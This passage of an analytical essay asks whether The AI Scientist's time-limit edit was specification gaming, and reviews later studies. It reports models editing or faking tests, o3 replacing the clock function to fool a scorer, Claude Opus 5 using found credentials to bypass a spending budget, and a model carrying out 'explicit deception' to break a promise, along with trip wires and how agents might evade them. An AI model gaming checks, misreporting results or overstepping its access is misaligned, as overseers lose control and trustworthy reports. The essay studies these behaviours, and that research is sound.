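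The edit caused an endless chain of runs, which broke the prompt's limit on their number. It therefore did not satisfy the specification as a whole, though it arguably satisfied the letter of the capitalised sentence about the command format.

The relaunched script did not do well on any measure either. Gaming looks like success on the measure being used, at least until somebody inspects it, but this script never finished or returned a result, and only brought The AI Scientist's own experiment to a halt. Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which exhausting a computer's memory was gaming, because it won games. In a class tournament in 1997, students entered programs that played a version of tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One evolved player requested moves extremely far away. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed,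 which forfeited the match.

The idea of perfect beliefs also helps in judging the time-limit edit. Suppose the prompt had explained that the limit was the developers' budget and that the experiment had to fit within it. If the model had then shortened the run, the original edit would look like a misunderstanding, but a misunderstanding could not explain raising the limit anyway. The 2024 reports don't show which would have happened, though experiments on later agents have tested clearer instructions like these.

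### The stronger claim of instrumental convergence

Specification gaming can occur in a single task with one badly specified objective, while instrumental convergence is a claim about agents in general. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, applied it to sufficiently intelligent agents and based it on instrumental reasons, which are reasons to want something for what it leads to. For example, a machine built only to make paperclips has an instrumental reason to avoid destruction, because it can expect there to be fewer paperclips if it is destroyed.

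In a weak sense, the time-limit edit is an example of instrumental convergence, because the model extended the limit as a means of getting a run to finish. But opening a file is also a means to an end, and people don't generally find that alarming. The thesis worries people because it suggests that agents will gather resources useful for almost any goal, or protect their access to them, whatever their task. Evidence for that would have to show a system seeking resources because they help, across tasks with different goals.

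The best evidence for convergence is that the developers saw the model try to extend the limit more than once. The system worked on hundreds of ideas, and a pattern across all of them might suggest convergence, but the ideas differed mainly in subject. Whenever a run timed out, the immediate goal was the same, to make a script finish. Repeated edits would therefore show that the model had a habit of responding to time-outs in a certain way, not that different goals had led it to the same means. The checkpoints and the relaunch edit do not strengthen the case, because the system could not use the resources they consumed.

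Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use a method that could distinguish a habit from an attempt to gain resources. In one of their tests, a model acting as a user's email assistant sorts a message from a colleague who recommends replacing that assistant. If the model tells the user to ignore the message, it may be protecting its rating, or it may just consider such messages unimportant. The researchers run a second version in which the colleague recommends replacing the assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program. They count only how much more often the model tells the user to ignore the message about itself than the one about the Slack assistant.

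For time limits, researchers could give a model one version of a task with an experiment that needs more time and another with a crash that extra time wouldn't fix. A model that seeks time as a means to its goal should raise the limit mainly in the first version, while a model with a careless habit might raise it in both. Researchers would then have to repeat the comparison with quite different goals. A model that raised limits before anything had timed out, to keep hours in reserve, would be even closer to what the thesis predicts.

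The thesis is disputed. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to work out how a rational agent would behave if its desires were random. The agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires, but Gallow did not find that it would be more likely than not to seek resources or its own survival. One objection is that the paper's models include nothing like gathering resources, which helps an agent by putting it in a better position later.

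Unlike the agents on both sides of this argument, the AI Scientist's language models learned from text and code that people had written. Programmers sometimes raise a limit to get rid of a time-out, and a model could copy that habit without reasoning about means and ends. Even if the models had a strong and general tendency to raise limits, ruling out imitation would take a further test.

*Institutional AI* (January 2026) cites a systematic review that found strong evidence of specification gaming but no clear example of fully intentional power-seeking. It suggests this was probably because the systems were not yet sophisticated enough, not because the theory was wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face six months later is a much better candidate for power-seeking than the time-limit edit, because that model gained access to outside servers. But one incident with one goal could not establish that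 systems with different goals tend to seek power.

### Whether intent matters for safety

Some people think the search for a motive is a distraction, because a disk fills up just as quickly whether the model is confused or scheming, and a cap on the number of processes stops a runaway script either way. The definitions of gaming leave out intent for a similar reason, since a designer needs to fix a misleading measure even if the system exploiting it has no mind.

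Containment should not depend on the cause of a failure, because whoever sets the limits on a machine cannot know which mistakes or schemes a future model will produce, and should not rely on its good intentions. The cause still matters to developers, who also have to stop the failure from recurring. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. Dharna and colleagues likewise separate flawed rewards, which usually call for a different reward, from environments with too few constraints, where designers have to fix bugs or enforce the limits they had left implicit.

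The time-limit edit has several possible causes, and each calls for a different response:

- If the model thought the limit was its own to choose, a sentence in the prompt could explain that it was a budget.
- If the model confused two timers, the error message should say that the harness had stopped the run.
- If earlier training had taught it to clear errors by any available means, a clearer prompt might help only partly, and the company that trained the model would need to change what it rewards.
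- If the model understood the limit and raised it anyway, the developers would have to keep the limit out of its reach and watch for other ways around it.

The developers could test this with what Amodei and colleagues call a trip wire, a weakness that designers deliberately leave in place and monitor. They could put a dummy timer in the experiment script, state in the prompt that it must stay at two hours, and enforce the real limit in the harness. Changing the dummy timer would immediately alert the developers without giving the experiment extra time. Without the instruction, the trip wire would also catch innocent repairs. Amodei and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm.

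The cause of the time-limit edit also affects what to expect from better models. If it came from a shallow understanding of the task, such edits should become rarer as models read instructions more accurately, as should mistakes like the relaunch edit. If it came from a tendency to get runs to finish by any available means, gaming could increase with capability because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a stronger algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. A more capable model might then find the limit in the harness as well.

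## What experiments on later agents say about the two readings

The 2024 reports leave open two explanations of the time-limit edit. The model may have misunderstood what the limit was for, or it may have understood and raised the limit anyway. Nobody did a second set of runs with a prompt that explained the limit. Researchers have since made such comparisons with newer models, though mostly with other rules.

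### An experiment that would separate the readings

Suppose a training script needs three minutes, and a timer in the script stops it after two. In half of the runs, the prompt does not mention the limit, as in 2024. In the other half, the prompt explains that two minutes is the experimenters' budget, that the model must not change it, and that the model may report that the experiment does not fit. In half of the runs in each group, the harness also enforces a two-minute limit, so raising the script's limit cannot give the run more time. The researchers count how often the model raises the script's limit after a time-out.

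| Condition | If the model misunderstands the limit | If the model knowingly games it |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, edit works | Edits are common | Edits are common |
| No rule, edit has no effect | Edits are common, and the model may repeat them | Edits are common at first; the model may then look for the limit in the harness |
| Clear rule, edit works | Edits almost stop | Some edits continue |
| Clear rule, edit has no effect | Edits almost stop | Some edits continue until the model sees that they fail |

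Suppose the model raised the limit after 30 of 100 time-outs without the rule. If it never did so in 100 time-outs with the rule, the true rate under the rule would probably be below 3 percent. If it still did so after 20 of the 100 time-outs with the rule, a misunderstanding about whose limit it was could not explain those edits. The model might have overlooked the rule, so the researchers should also check, in separate runs, that it can state the rule when asked.

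If the edits stopped entirely under a clear rule against them, the result would be harder to interpret. A model that had misunderstood would stop, but so would one that knew the developers would object and had raised the limit only because nobody had forbidden it. Edits that continue despite a clear rule are therefore stronger evidence of gaming than their absence is of misunderstanding.

Researchers could use the same design to study the relaunch edit, adding a sentence explaining that a separate program starts every run. But if the model makes that edit on only one idea in 515, they would need about 1,500 runs without the sentence to be reasonably sure of seeing the edit at least once.

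### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) comes close to this design by giving agents programming problems with faulty unit tests. For example, a test might check for 5 when the written description implies that the function should return 4. Other problems have two tests that contradict each other. The agent can submit up to ten times and sees which tests failed. A program that follows the description cannot pass, so every pass counts as cheating.

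The researchers tried four prompts on short problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with the loosest prompt, which told it to follow the description and pass all the tests. That rate fell to 1 percent with the strictest prompt, which told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent.

GPT-5's result is roughly what one would expect if unclear instructions had caused most of the cheating. The loosest prompt gave the model two conflicting instructions, and passing the tests at least satisfied one of them. But the strictest prompt also gave the model something else to do, so the rule alone may not explain the change.

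Stricter instructions reduced cheating much less on larger problems taken from real software projects. GPT-5 cheated on 66 percent of these problems with a looser prompt and 54 percent with a strict one. For Claude Opus 4.1, the rate fell from 55 to 50 percent.

All four prompts for the short problems prohibited changing the tests, and the researchers discouraged it on the larger problems too. Yet on the larger problems with contradictory tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. An unclear rule does not easily explain this. The edits were not necessarily dishonest, though, because the tests were wrong and a programmer with permission would have corrected them.

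Zhong and colleagues also let agents end a task by flagging it for a person. With that option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger problems with contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 percent, and o3's from 49 to 12, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The AI Scientist's repair loop had no option to flag a task for a person. Repeated attempts also seem to increase cheating. Across all the models in *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent.

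Restricting the agents' access to the tests also had a large effect. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable problems. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing them. It did not stop models from writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

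### Shortcuts that agents recognise

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work more like The AI Scientist's. Each agent repeatedly edits a script to improve predictions from a table of data, and two of the three tasks contain both a real pattern and a shortcut. In one of them, measurements from the same source, such as a single device, appear in both the training data and the public test. An agent can get an excellent public score by averaging a device's earlier values, but this method fails on a hidden test with new devices.

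Seven agents each worked through 180 task variants, half of which had a prompt that warned against reward-hacking shortcuts. The warning lowered the overall rate of reward hacking only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement, and DeepSeek V4 Pro took shortcuts more often when warned.

| Study and task | Model | Looser prompt or no warning | Stricter prompt or warning |
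|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues, short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Zhong and colleagues, larger problems | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues, larger problems | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Prasad and colleagues, data tasks | GPT-5.4 | 62% | 38% |
| Prasad and colleagues, data tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 65% |
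| Prasad and colleagues, data tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% | 59% |

Another language model then read the runs that both language-model judges had classed as reward hacking. For six of the seven agents, it found signs that the agent was aware of the shortcut in at least 88 percent of these runs. Being aware of the shortcut did not always mean knowing it was wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78 percent of its runs and questioned it in about 1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned whether the method was valid in 35 percent of its runs and submitted the result anyway, which is much better evidence that it knew it was doing something wrong.

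The overall rates may be somewhat too high as a measure of deliberate cheating, because the judges could also count a solution with clean code as reward hacking if it did much worse on the hidden test. Ordinary overfitting can produce that result.

In a small pilot study, the same researchers removed four explicit prohibitions, such as the one against training on the test data, from an existing benchmark. The agent cheated in four of five runs without the prohibitions and in none of four with them. This is weak evidence because the runs also differed in length and in the model under training. Still, the results may differ from those of the main experiment partly because "do not train on this file" is easier to follow than a general warning about shortcuts. A rule against changing a two-hour limit would be equally specific.

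Specific rules do not always work either. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the exact exploit each test measured. The exploit rate fell almost to zero in a sales task where a model could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, but it fell only slightly in programming tasks with one incorrect unit test.

### Agents that change clocks and budgets

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were reward hacking in its evaluations, and some of the cases involved time. Zhong and colleagues cite METR's finding that o3 had replaced the function that reads the clock to trick the scoring program. This is more serious than lengthening a time limit, because a false clock makes the reported result wrong. A longer limit gives an experiment more time, but anyone who checks can still see how long it took.

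One of METR's tasks was to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports ten attempts at this task by o3, all of which an automated judge classed as reward hacking. A model is very unlikely to mistake a request for a faster script for a request to interfere with the measurement, so gaming is the more natural reading here.

METR also tried telling models not to cheat. Prasad and colleagues write that this reduced cheating in narrow settings but might not work on other models. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* adapts one of METR's tasks and several others, and reports that o3 often cheated even when told not to.

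The closest later case to the time-limit edit involved a spending limit. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave research agents $500 per run to improve a smaller model. The budget covered training the model, testing it and using other models to generate data, while the agent's own thinking was billed to a separate account. Shortly after one run began, Claude Opus 5 found the credentials for that account in its working environment. It wrote scripts that checked its remaining budget before and after each request, and sent requests to about 14 models. The balance did not change, which confirmed that the requests bypassed the budget. A monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests worth about six cents.

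Opus 5 checked the balance before and after each request to test whether it could spend without being charged. There is no comparable evidence from 2024, when the AI Scientist's model changed a number after a time-out, with no sign that it knew whose limit it was. Opus 5 could have assumed that any credentials in its environment were available for use, but that would not explain the balance checks.

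Opus 5 was not short of money either. It had only just started, and its five comparable runs in the main results spent about $1,910 of a combined $2,500. Seeking more resources before running out is closer to what instrumental convergence predicts than responding to an error is. Still, this was one run among about forty, and the researchers ended it before the agent had made much use of the extra access.

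Other agents have kept to their time limits. In *1GC-7RC*, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents between 40 and 120 minutes to train models for each of seven tasks. The rules stated the time budget, a separate program enforced it, and the researchers disqualified any run that got around it. The failures they describe in 245 runs are mostly faulty code and incompatible files, plus one refusal to work. None is an attempt to extend the time. GPT-5.5 used only half of its time on average.

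The two research agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* could check at any time how much time, computing and money for model fees they had left. Both spent less than half of their budget for model fees, and one declared its project finished seven hours early, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper. An agent with a general drive to gather resources would be unlikely to leave so many unused. Unlike The AI Scientist's model, these agents also knew roughly what their limits were from the start.

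The relaunch edit and the checkpoints resemble "resource exhaustion", a category in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour by coding agents. The category covers endless loops, filled disks and too many processes. It applies whenever an agent uses far more resources than its task reasonably needs, whatever the reason. A high count would therefore show that such overuse is still common, but not that it is deliberate.

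### What a model believes the grader wants

In all these studies, researchers infer what a model understood from its actions and its written reasoning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, instead changed what the model believed. They used versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, in which an automated grader scored the model's answers. The run had no safety training, so these versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released.

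They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced the same situation, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but can finish the job only by using it.

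| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This is close to the experiment that would separate the two readings, except that the rule stays the same and the model's beliefs vary. If the model had misunderstood the promise, both copies should have broken it about equally often. The difference of 78 percentage points in the late version must come from what the copies had learned about the grader and the leadership. In one of the examples that Højmark and colleagues selected, the model describes its plan as "explicit deception" and carries it out.

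The documents covered situations much like the test, which may have made the effect larger. But the researchers found a similar pattern in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying a report. They also taught the models invented preferences about coding style, which did not involve honesty. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

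Some of these models referred to a grader that nobody had mentioned in the task. The AI Scientist's model had no visible score to improve while it repaired code, which is one argument for an innocent reading of its edits. That argument is weaker for similar edits by newer agents, because a model that has learned to expect a grader may behave as if there were one.

Reinforcement learning also makes models game tests that differ from their training tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, where only one model in each pair had received reinforcement learning meant to improve its reasoning. In every pair, the model with this training gamed its tasks more often, by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms. The average increase was 301 percent on programming tasks and 43 percent on the others. Much of this training uses programming problems with automatic checks, so models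 may have learned from those problems that passing the check is what counts.

### A system with a score to exploit

Sakana AI had a clearer case of gaming six months after The AI Scientist. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's chips. The system tested each kernel for correctness and speed and developed new ones from the best. The company reported that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code.

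Outside users soon found that some of the kernels were wrong or much slower than reported. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a way to cheat. A memory-related weakness in the evaluation code had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company said it had strengthened the evaluation and would revise its paper.

In this case the kernels were scored, and one that exploited the weakness scored better, so the system would keep it and build on it. This meets the usual definitions of specification gaming whether or not the language model understood the flaw, because a system that tries many kernels can find a weakness by accident and then keep the kernel that exploits it. The case therefore shows how well selection finds loopholes, but gives little evidence about what a model knows when it writes a single edit.

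Outsiders could test the kernels by running them and measuring their speed. No one has been able to test the time-limit edit this way, because the screenshot does not match any run in the released logs.

### From later models to those of 2024

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek Coder and Llama 3.1 405B predate most of the training that these studies link to gaming. Their developers had tuned them after the initial training, but none was a reasoning model like o3. A high rate of cheating in o3 or GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence of what the four models were doing when they edited experiments for The AI Scientist.

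The most direct evidence about Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which includes the model's October 2024 version. That version cheated less than its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and far less than o3. It was released two months after The AI Scientist, so it was not the version that edited the experiments. It also served as the judge in the comparison, and a model may be lenient towards its own work. Prasad and colleagues tested two other judges for this bias and found no significant effect.

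OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which followed GPT-4o and is also not a reasoning model, rarely cheated in *ImpossibleBench*. On the larger problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues had only 13 successful cases of cheating by GPT-4.1 to classify, even after combining two versions of the experiment.

Models without reasoning training also sometimes game their tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found increases from rates that were already above zero, and one of their starting models was DeepSeek V3, a general-purpose model from the end of 2024. Some of the difference may also reflect ability, because the earlier model in a pair sometimes could not get far enough in a complicated task to exploit it. A lack of ability would not have kept The AI Scientist from extending its time limit, since changing one number in a script takes very little skill.

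The results for newer models therefore make it more plausible that a language model would knowingly raise a limit, but they cannot show that a particular model did so two years earlier. Researchers could test two of the four models directly, because the weights of DeepSeek Coder and Llama 3.1 405B are public. They could use the original experiment prompt with a limit of a few minutes to produce hundreds of time-outs, then compare the models' repairs with and without a rule against raising the limit.
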